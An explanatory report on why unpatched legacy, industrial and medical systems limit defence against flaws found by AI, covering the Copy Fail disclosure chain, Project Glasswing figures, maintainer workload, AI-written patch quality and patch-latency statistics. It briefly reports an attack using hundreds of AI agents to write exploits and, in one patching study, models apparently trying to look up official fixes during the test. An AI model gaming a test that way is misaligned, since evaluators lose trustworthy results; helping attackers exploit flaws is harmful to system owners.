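# Unpatched legacy and industrial systems as a limit on defence against vulnerabilities found by AI

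## How a flaw is found and fixed, and why some systems never receive the fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The usual fix is a patch, a change to the software that removes the mistake. A patch protects a computer only once it is installed there. Phones often install patches overnight, without the owner noticing. In a factory or a hospital, installation can take months, and some machines never get a patch.

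AI systems can now search software for flaws much faster than human specialists, which helps a criminal looking for a way into a product as much as the company repairing it. Patching therefore works as a defence only if owners install the fixes before attackers use the flaws. AI companies and governments have to judge whether owners will do so when they decide who may use a model with strong hacking skills. A flaw that such a model finds stays useful to an attacker until the owner installs the fix, or for as long as the machine runs if the owner never does.

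### One flaw, from discovery to the factory

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, passed through nearly every stage in public during 2026. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs servers, phones and a good deal of industrial equipment. The security company Theori (2026) reports that its AI code-analysis tool identified the flaw in about an hour. A change meant to speed up encryption had introduced it in 2017. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that an ordinary user can alter the copy of a trusted program in a machine's memory and so become "root", the administrator with full control of that machine.

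Theori reported the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March. Researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to write a fix, usually 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, withholds the details for another 30 days so that users can install the fix (Willis, 2025). The deadline puts pressure on makers who might otherwise ignore a report. Withholding the details makes it harder for attackers to write an exploit, a working method or program that uses a flaw to attack a system.

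Kernel developers fixed Copy Fail in the source code on 1 April, nine days after the report. Most users did not have the fix yet because Linux is an upstream project, meaning that other makers build its code into their own products and have to pick up each fix and pass it on. The kernel developers released the fix in the newest lines of the kernel, but many products use older lines that the developers also maintain. On the day the flaw became public, James (2026) warned in *CVE-2026-31431* that the affected lines before 6.18 still had no fix. The current business versions of Red Hat and SUSE Linux that UCLA listed as vulnerable both used line 6.12.

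The distributions, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, come next in the chain. They package the kernel with other software into a complete operating system. Theori published the flaw and a working exploit on 29 April. CERT-EU, in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), reported that no distribution had yet shipped a corrected kernel, but CyberScoop, in *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*, reported that the major distributions had patched beforehand. CERT-EU's account is more likely, because it agrees with James's warning and with Nestor (2026), who reported the distributions' patches on 3 May in *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others*.

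The distributions had 28 days between the source fix and the publication, close to Project Zero's 30, and apparently did not use them. One reason is that nobody seems to have told them. According to Techzine, a finder would normally report such a flaw to a private mailing list that serves the distributions, but this did not happen. The kernel's security team and that list work under different rules, so a report to the team does not automatically reach the list. There was also little warning in the public source code. The developers described their change as removing complexity that brought no benefit, and did not mention an attack.

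Attackers moved faster, and UCLA cited reports of real attacks by 30 April. CyberScoop reported that on 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. Copy Fail was not strictly a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that attackers can use before any fix is available. The fix had been in the source code for four weeks, but that made no practical difference to somebody running Debian on 29 April.

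An attacker must gain some access to the machine by other means before Copy Fail is of any use, a Rapid7 researcher told CyberScoop. Administrators could switch off the faulty part of the kernel while they waited for a fix, although James passed on a warning that the published instructions would fail on a few common business kernels because that part is built into them.

Siemens' advisory on the flaw, *SSA-328642* (2026), came later still, on 8 September, 160 days after the source fix. It has 67 product entries, 59 of them for variants of the touchscreen panels workers use to operate machinery. Siemens offered an update for 60 entries and said no fix was currently available for the other seven, which include a module for its S7-1500 line of industrial controllers. It advised owners to let only trusted staff use the Linux command line on the products and to run only applications from trusted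 sources.

The plant's owner is responsible for the final two stages, testing and installation, and the public record does not cover them. Patch latency is the time from the disclosure of a flaw, or from the release of its fix, to installation on a given system. An owner who updated a panel on the day of the Siemens advisory would have had a latency of zero counted from that announcement, but 132 days counted from the day Theori published the exploit. The longer figure matters more to an attacker, who could have used the exploit from the day it was published.

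Other flaws besides Copy Fail have this problem. Willis calls the delay between a fix in an upstream project and its arrival in other makers' products the "upstream patch gap", and started publishing the dates of Project Zero's reports in the hope of shrinking it. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed 57 flaws from that year's reports as fixed, 54 of them within 90 days, and six more that had passed their deadline without a fix. Makers' repair times are recorded to the day, but the team knew the date that matters to users, when the first user's device received protection, for only 11 of the 57 fixed flaws. The other 46 fixes may also have reached devices, but the team does not know when.

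### Computers that run machines

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical processes. Its main part is industrial control systems (ICS), which run factories, power grids and waterworks. At the lowest level, these systems often use a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that directly runs a pump, valve or conveyor belt. Hospitals face similar difficulties with networked medical devices such as infusion pumps and scanners, where a failed update can put a patient at risk.

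These machines stay in use for a long time. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the typical life of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computer components. A controller bought in 2017, the year the Copy Fail mistake entered the kernel, may well still be running in 2032.

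Industrial systems are also hard to interrupt, because a restart in a continuous process may stop production or create a hazard. Stouffer and colleagues explain that both the maker and the user have to test an OT update thoroughly, that the owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and that the system may need revalidation, which means showing again that it works as required. Often only one supplier can service the equipment, and an owner who installs outside security software without that supplier's consent can lose support. The handbook's rule is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable," so a plant manager who delays a patch may be following good practice.

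### Four reasons a system stays unpatched

"Unpatched" covers four situations, and they call for different remedies.

1. A fix exists and the owner could install it, but has not. An office worker who has been clicking "remind me later" for a month is in this position. Patching works here, and the remedy is to get it done, through automatic updates or through deadlines like those the US government sets for its own agencies.

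2. A fix exists but has to wait for a shutdown, a test or the maker's approval. Take a bottling plant with one of the Siemens panels: the update is ready, but the line runs day and night and the next planned stop is two months off. The owner can test faster or stop more often. In the meantime the plant needs a compensating control, which is a protection placed around a system, such as isolation or traffic filtering, because the system itself cannot be fixed for now.

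3. No fix will ever come. The familiar example is an old home computer past its end of support, the date after which the maker issues no more security fixes. It happens to equipment too. AhnLab's *Siemens Product Family May 2026 Routine Security Update Advisory* (2026) mentions some models in the KACO blueplanet series, which are solar inverters, with no fix available or planned. The owner can replace the product or, if the maker sells it, buy extended support. Until then only compensating controls help.

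4. The device is insecure by design: it obeys any command it receives, because its design includes no check on the sender. A PLC of this kind opens a valve for anybody on its network who sends the right message. An ordinary patch would not help, since the device is working as its designers intended. Stouffer and colleagues note that many OT systems lack password protection and encryption, and that older ones may not have the computing power to add them. What remains is to keep strangers off the network, or to buy a device that does check.

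A system can move from one of these categories to another, or belong to more than one. A computer that is unpatched only because its owner neglects it becomes unfixable on the day its support ends, and an old PLC can be both out of support and insecure by design. The seven Siemens entries without an update can't yet be classified. Siemens wrote that it was preparing further fixes but did not promise one for each product. For now, the owners of these products have the same means of protection as the owner of an abandoned device.

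Faster discovery of flaws by AI matters in the first three situations because each new flaw gives an attacker a new means of attack. In the last situation, the controller accepts commands from anyone, so an attacker doesn't need a flaw. The controller's safety depends on who can reach it and whether an intruder knows which commands do damage.

### The British warning of a "patch wave"

On 1 May 2026, two days after Copy Fail became public, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued that the industry had for years put short-term gain ahead of sound products and so built up "technical debt", old and weak code that somebody will eventually have to repair. Skilled people using AI can now exploit that debt at scale. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that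 he expected a "forced correction" across all types of software, with makers disclosing and fixing many old flaws within a short time. Software makers were already using AI to search their own products for flaws, some of them through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The advice is to patch internet-exposed systems first, meaning those that anyone on the public internet can reach without passing through a protected entry point, then work inwards, and to let updates install automatically wherever possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes Whitehouse as saying that "patching alone will not always suffice", because some technology is out of support and cannot receive updates. The advice for such technology is to replace it or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming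 ‘patch wave’* summarises the agency's warning that some legacy technology may no longer be viable.

This is sensible advice, but it assumes that most owners can absorb many more patches, faster, and that the systems that can't take them are few enough, or replaceable enough, to deal with separately. The first assumption is already disputed for ordinary office networks. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells security software, told Infosecurity Magazine that most enterprises have no continuous view of which of their systems are exposed, and that many scan for flaws monthly or even quarterly.

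For industrial equipment, both patching and replacement look doubtful. The NCSC recommends automatic patching of running systems provided it does not disrupt service, but disruption is the reason plant operators don't patch. Replacement is slow when equipment has a working life of 10 to 15 years. It also wouldn't improve security if the new controller, though fully supported, still executed every command it received.

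## Counting what AI finds and how much is fixed at the source

Owners can install a patch only after somebody has written one, and most of the flaws that AI has recently found in open-source software have no known patch. The fullest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking capabilities, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects.

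According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within a month. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had by then flagged 23,019 possible flaws of all severities. The public dashboard covers only the open-source scan, so the figures below exclude flaws that partners find and fix in their own products.

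### What each number on the dashboard means

The latest counts from Anthropic (2026) are dated 2 November. In the table, "maintainers" means the people who look after an open-source project, many of whom are volunteers.

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that an outside security firm has examined |
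| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after outside review and 3,225 sent without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported findings that the project has since fixed |

Anthropic skipped outside review for 3,225 findings and sent them straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. About 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor reported to a maintainer.

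Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people. It uses six outside firms to reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write the report. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Some flaws the firms have confirmed have yet to be reported.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which Anthropic calls the true-positive rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. The rate does not cover the 3,225 findings that skipped outside review. It also can't safely be applied to the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the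 findings that look most serious.

### 217 fixes or 629

A week after the update, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates, a rate of about 0.6%, and called the result "a staggering failure".

VulnCheck got the figure of 217 by counting the entries marked as fixed in a ledger that Anthropic keeps on its website, separate from the dashboard. The ledger has 7,349 entries, one for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. A new entry shows only a date and a code computed from the finding's details, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered those details. Anthropic adds the status and severity once it has sent the report, and names the project when the disclosure window closes.

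Both counts can be right. The dashboard total covers every reported finding that a project has fixed, including those whose details are still secret. The ledger's "fixed" label seems to appear mainly on findings that Anthropic has already made public. In September, when 202 entries had the label, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could count the projects they belonged to, which would have been impossible if their details were still secret. If so, a fix made in October raises the dashboard total at the next update but may not show in the ledger until months later. However, Anthropic has not published a reconciliation of the two counts, and Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, treats the mismatch as a sign of careless records.

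The choice of count matters most for the trend. VulnCheck reported 15 additional fixes between early September and early November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The 629 figure is the better estimate of how many flaws have been fixed, but outsiders cannot check it entry by entry, as they can the minimum of 217.

VulnCheck also misread the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger "duplicate" as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own, so the rise is evidence of double counting. Anthropic cut three of its totals in November for this reason, and the 37,966 candidates probably include more repeats that nobody has spotted yet. Garrity's September review found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic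 reported them, which is better evidence that others are getting to the same flaws first.

The right denominator for the share fixed depends on the question. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so their record is best measured against reported flaws. They had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%, by November. The share was 6% in May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the first counts of 97 patched and 1,596 reported. Many of the reports are recent. The ledger listed only about 2,300 reported or fixed findings in early September, so more than half of the November total may still have been inside the usual 90-day window. The number of candidates matters more for judging the risk from attackers, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws whether or not Anthropic has reported them.

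### What maintainers make of the reports

Maintainers were short of time before Glasswing began. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some were now getting hundreds at once. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that early average could only include flaws already fixed.

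The best-documented case is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on an enormous range of devices. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless AI output. By October, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had stopped calling these reports "slop" because they were "typically accurate and correct", though far too long (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

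Better reports increased the workload because maintainers could no longer dismiss them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October so anyone could help. He described the change as part of a survival strategy for maintainers close to their limit. It gives up some secrecy, but over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

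Then came OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched on 8 October to get around its own bottleneck. It sends findings to projects that sign up without any human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends it for projects that already keep up with their serious reports. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdict two weeks later:

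- five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance;
- three were not bugs at all;
- one was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have created the flaw it warned about.

Claude had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases in the batch, or 91%, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

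Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports more favourable results for the scanner. Professional testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, rated Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, since an engineer can confirm those straight away. These results do not contradict the curl results, because Claude rated almost everything in the curl batch as low severity.

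However, Claude tends to overrate severity. Garrity found that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In Anthropic's own figures from May, reviewers agreed with Claude's rating for 62.4% of 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical. Anyone using these totals to judge the danger should discount the "high or critical" counts by a third to a half.

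Another approach is to do more of the checking before reports reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves maintainers work, but someone still has to check the findings.

### Makers that can fix their own products

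Companies that own their code have moved much faster. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Anthropic's dashboard lists fewer than half as many fixes in total. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Microsoft's includes flaws that people found without Claude, but counting rules alone can't explain so large a difference.

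Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and proposes repairs. It attributed the speed to these firms fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure.

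Microsoft has paid engineers who know the code, and it can send their fixes directly to customers' computers. An industrial manufacturer may have such engineers but no direct way to deliver their fixes, and it depends on upstream projects for much of its software, as Siemens did with Copy Fail.

### Fixes written by AI

If people are the bottleneck, one remedy would be to have AI write the patches too. 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested how well this works in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet). The test used six serious flaws in open-source software, including Copy Fail. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Each fix changed several parts of the code.

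The researchers gave the flaws to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They tested three working conditions, ranging from a single attempt to free exploration of the code, and wrote nine sets of instructions for each flaw, some of them deliberately wrong about the cause or the fix. Repeating each combination 20 times produced 540 patches per model for each flaw, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently tried to look up the official fix. Both models then graded every remaining patch against that fix, and people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed.

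1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but also changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Nearly all the patches in the last row left the original flaw at least partly open. TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that 49.3% of all patches did this, another 2.3% added a new flaw, and 2.2% did both. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the instructions were correct and 15% when they were wrong. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place.

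The researchers deliberately picked hard cases and ran mid-2026 models at default settings, so the 26% should not be read as the success rate for an average flaw. After publication, critics argued that limits on cost and tools might have held the models back, and 1Password accepted that this is possible. The models also did most of the grading, so some grades may be wrong.

Still, the study shows that checking patches is harder than producing them. Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, so at the average success rate one clean fix costs about ten dollars, but someone then has to pick it out from about three bad ones. In its reply to 1Password, Anthropic agreed that writing patches had outpaced checking them, and recommended testing each patch by running the program and leaving the final decision to experts on the code. For a factory, the patches that changed the program's behaviour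 (20.1%) would be nearly as troubling as the failures, because a controller that starts to reject valid commands can stop a production line.

The most favourable figures come from a programme run by the security company Trail of Bits, which by August had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases and counted 1,357 of them as confirmed. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of the confirmed bugs, about a third, and had yet to decide on another 213 fixes. This is much higher than Glasswing's 12%, and a likely reason is that the programme sends fixes with its reports. However, the totals include ordinary bugs and do not separate patches written by AI from those engineers wrote or corrected. At curl, a few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

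Funding may also help. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into an open-source security fund, with grants for patching flaws in widely used projects and for automating scanning and patching.

### Two fixes that took weeks to announce

Sometimes the delay comes after the fix is written, as it did with flaws that Abhinav Agarwal, a software engineer, used AI to find in two open-source components. Manufacturers build these components into equipment for hospitals and power grids. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, he reports that each search took less than a week and that both projects confirmed the flaws and began publishing source fixes within a day.

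Many imaging systems contain DCMTK, a toolkit for DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Agarwal found five flaws in it, including one that could expose records showing which patients were due for a scan. The other component, libIEC61850, handles communication between devices in electrical substations. It had four flaws, the worst of which let an outsider run commands on a deliberately weakened laboratory version. CISA coordinated the announcements for both.

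| Step in 2026 | DCMTK | libIEC61850 |
|---|---|---|
| First fixes in the public source code | 12 May | 8 May |
| Official number reserved for one of the flaws | 22 June | 9 June |
| CISA advisory | 30 June | 23 July |
| Numbered release with the fixes | None when Agarwal wrote | 23 July |
| Time from first fix to advisory | 49 days | 76 days |

The dates of the first fixes come from Agarwal. The dates when the CVE numbers were reserved come from Lutra Security's copies of the official records, *CVE-2026-50003* (2026) and *CVE-2026-49035* (2026). In each case, at least a month passed between the maintainers' first public fix and the reservation of a number. The records don't include a reason for the wait.

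Users had no normal update to install when the DCMTK advisory appeared. Agarwal (2026) noted that day in *OFFIS DCMTK* that the fixes were in the project's development code but not in any release. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50254* (2026), the official record for another of the five flaws, points users to a snapshot of that code and recommends downloading the next release "once it becomes available". A hospital can do little with a snapshot, because it bought a finished imaging system that only the maker can rebuild and test.

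DCMTK also shows that the term "patched" is ambiguous. Anthropic's dashboard defines a patched flaw as one for which maintainers have created and released a fix, while its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed". The DCMTK flaws were not Glasswing findings, but under the glossary's definition they would have counted as patched in May, even though manufacturers had no numbered release to adopt.

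During such a gap, an attacker can read the fix and work out what it repairs. Neither CISA advisory reported any attacks, but Agarwal points to a 2025 case involving Ivanti, which makes equipment for remote access to company networks. The security firm Mandiant judged that hackers linked to China had probably studied a routine-looking Ivanti update and were using the flaw it fixed weeks before the company announced it. AI makes it easier to search for such flaws. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) introduces research into fixes in a project's main code that are missing from its released versions, and says that looking for them used to be very hard and is now very easy.

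Agarwal proposes issuing an interim warning that names the component and versions at risk as soon as a fix becomes public. Buyers could also require suppliers to list the open-source parts in their products and to watch those projects for fixes. Two cases chosen by the person who reported them can't show how common such delays are, but they do show that a fast response from maintainers is not enough to prevent delays.

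### Old programs without source code

Everything counted so far on Anthropic's dashboard is open source, so anyone can read the code as programmers wrote it. Most old industrial and medical devices run built-in software (firmware) that outsiders can get only as a binary, the string of numbers that the processor executes. Binaries are much harder for people to understand, and this has given old products some protection.

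Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, tested that protection in 2026 on a program he had written in 1986 for the Apple II, an early home computer. According to *40-Year-Old Bug. Claude Found It Before the Author Did*, he gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the binary, with no notes or names to explain it. Claude worked out the program's logic and found an error that had gone unnoticed for four decades. When told to jump to a line that did not exist, the program carried on without reporting a mistake. The repair took four instructions. Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* quotes his conclusion that both attackers and defenders will use AI to find flaws faster.

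This was one short program for a simple processor, and the bug was a nuisance with no obvious value to an attacker. It shows that a model could read machine code for a long-obsolete computer, but not how often a model would find a serious flaw in the much larger firmware of a modern infusion pump. Agarwal cites a May 2026 report in which Google's Threat Intelligence Group said that hackers linked to governments were asking AI models to search device firmware for flaws that would let them in without a password. He does not say whether they found any.

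No dashboard like Anthropic's exists for this kind of software, so nobody outside the companies and governments searching it can say how many flaws AI has found. Only the manufacturer can fix the flaws, since outsiders do not have the source code. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or dropped the product, a researcher who finds a flaw may have nobody to report it to.

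## Measuring whether fixes are installed before attacks arrive

Office laptops, servers and network equipment are the easiest computers to patch because their makers still issue fixes and owners can usually restart them overnight. But businesses fully patched a smaller share of the most dangerous flaws in 2025 than in 2024, and attackers often struck before patching was complete.

The main evidence is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study in which the telecoms company pools data from almost a hundred contributors. It covers more than 22,000 breaches, and its patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a flaw, which accounted for 31% of known cases, up from 20% a year earlier according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October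 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The figures are therefore a baseline, and those for 2026 may be worse.

### What the figures count

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records and published its own analysis of them. The third row of the table comes from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), and the other two come from Verizon. All three rows appear to concern flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalog.

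| Measure | Previous year | Latest year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to full patching | 32 days | 43 days | How long an organisation took to fix a flaw on all its affected machines |
| Flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% | Flaws that an organisation fixed on all its affected machines |
| Still open seven days after CISA listed the flaw | 60.0% | 68.1% | Single copies of a flaw, each on one machine |

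In the first two rows, the median of 43 days probably covers only the 26% of flaws that organisations fully fixed. It can't cover all the flaws, because organisations hadn't finished fixing most of them. Out of every 100 flaws, organisations would have fully fixed 26, 13 of them within 43 days, and left 74 unfinished. Blizine (2026), reposting an article from the trade publication Dark Reading, reports that organisations had partly fixed 58% of the flaws and had not touched 16%.

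"Fully" is a strict standard, since a company that patches 990 of its 1,000 laptops has only partly fixed the flaw. Qualys counts each laptop separately, and by that count businesses had closed 91.1% of instances of the flaws by the end of the period. The two results are compatible. If each machine had an independent 91% chance of getting the patch, a flaw present on 14 machines would have only a 27% chance of disappearing from all of them. Real machines are not independent, since one update system may serve them all. But a high rate per machine can still leave most organisations with an unpatched machine, and an attacker may need only one.

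### Why a median is a poor guide

In the Qualys records, the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it was nine days in both years, and the mean fell from 32 days to 24. Yet the share of copies still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%. Both averages leave out unfixed copies, so they can stay the same or improve while more machines remain vulnerable.

This also weakens Qualys' interpretation. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) compares patching teams to an engine that runs as fast as ever under a heavier load. The steady median shows only that teams were as quick as before with the copies they patched, and they may have become slower with the rest.

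If the 43-day median were a half-life, as in radioactive decay, half the flaws would be gone after 43 days and half of the remainder after another 43, so the share still open after *t* days would be 2^(−*t*/43). The table compares this with what Qualys observed. Because the 43 days apply to whole organisations and the Qualys curve to single copies, the table also includes a half-life of 17 days, roughly when the observed curve passes 50%.

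| Days after CISA's listing | Open with a 43-day half-life | Open with a 17-day half-life | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 75% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 32% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 9% |

Neither half-life fits, because a half-life assumes that every open copy has the same chance of a fix each day, however long it has been open. In practice, some owners were very quick and had fixed 12% of the copies before CISA listed the flaw. During the first four weeks, owners fixed about 3% of the remaining copies each day. Between day 280 and day 364, the rate was below 0.1% a day, and at that pace halving the remainder would take more than two years. About 47 million copies were still open at the end.

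The type of equipment explains much of the difference. Qualys looked separately at 52 well-known flaws and found that the median for employees' computers was consistently under 14 days. It was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment, and 125 days for one in WebLogic, which runs business applications on servers. Qualys blames the need to schedule changes, the cost of downtime and updates that staff must install by hand. Plant operators have the same problems. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports the highest unpatched rates for development tools, followed by virtual machine software and remote management tools.

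The mean time to install a fix can be much longer than the median, because a minority of machines take so long. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common toolkit for building business software, the median was 49 days and the mean was 266. CIS's *Security Stagflation* mistakenly calls Verizon's 43-day median a mean, which makes the slowest fixes look much faster than they were.

Over four years, the share of vulnerabilities still open seven days after the listing stayed between 60% and 71%, which Verizon suggests may reflect a "speed of light" for patching. Zafran's *Patches Take Weeks, Exploits Take Hours* quotes Verizon's remark that the rate "barely moved" despite three years of new tools and rules. Zafran and Qualys both sell products meant to speed up patching, so they have an interest in describing manual patching as hopeless. Employees' computers are patched faster, which suggests that the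 limit applies to cautious, hand-approved changes rather than to all patching. Businesses also fixed 68% more copies of vulnerabilities than the year before, although the number to fix grew by 78%.

### How soon the attacks come

Google's security firm Mandiant tracks the time to exploit, which is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack. Qualys cites Mandiant's mean as minus one day for 2024 and minus seven days for 2025, so on average the first known attack came before the fix.

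A mean can be negative because the first attack on a zero-day comes before the fix and is counted as a negative number of days. In a hypothetical example, if attackers first use four flaws 40 days before a fix exists and six others 15 days after, the mean is minus seven days, even though owners had two weeks to patch most of the flaws. The figure does show that patching can't prevent many of the first attacks, but Qualys goes too far in treating it as proof that the race to patch is over.

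The first attacks also rarely target everybody. Qualys traces the history of Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. For about 30 days before the flaw became public, attackers used it against chosen targets, including Tibetan organisations. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware groups started using it after that. An ordinary company that patched in the first weeks would have escaped the ransomware, even though it patched after the first attacks.

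Patching was also usually too slow by the stricter test of whether the average organisation patched a flaw before attackers first used it. Of Qualys' 52 flaws, attackers used 26 before disclosure and three on the same day. For most of the other 23, attackers struck before the average organisation had patched. The first attack on the WebLogic flaw, for example, came 71 days after disclosure, when the average organisation needed another 54 days to patch it. Overall, attackers were faster for 88% of the 52 flaws. That rate can't be applied to all flaws, because Qualys chose ones with a complete attack history, which probably favours famous flaws. It also used the mean patching time, which the slowest machines push up.

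A fix can help an attacker, as in the Ivanti case, because the parts of the program it changes show where the flaw is. With AI, attackers can exploit a published flaw very quickly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write and test exploits, took control of the first real system in under four hours, and broke into at least 440 exposed installations in 48 countries. An owner who waited for the monthly update day would have installed the fix too late to prevent a break-in.

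### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

Staff can patch flaws only at a limited rate, so the backlog grows whenever new ones are found faster than that.

Suppose a company can fix 100 flaws a week and 90 arrive, so it keeps up. If AI raises arrivals to 120 a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. A new flaw then goes unfixed for more than ten weeks, although the team works as fast as before. Raising capacity to 120 a week would stop the backlog growing but not shrink it. To clear it within another year, the company would need to fix 140 a week.

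Delays grow even before flaws arrive faster than they can be fixed, because flaws come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one repair at a time, the average time from arrival to fix is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). With 90 arrivals a week and a capacity of 100, that is a tenth of a week, or less than a day. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 99, the average becomes a week, which is ten times as long.

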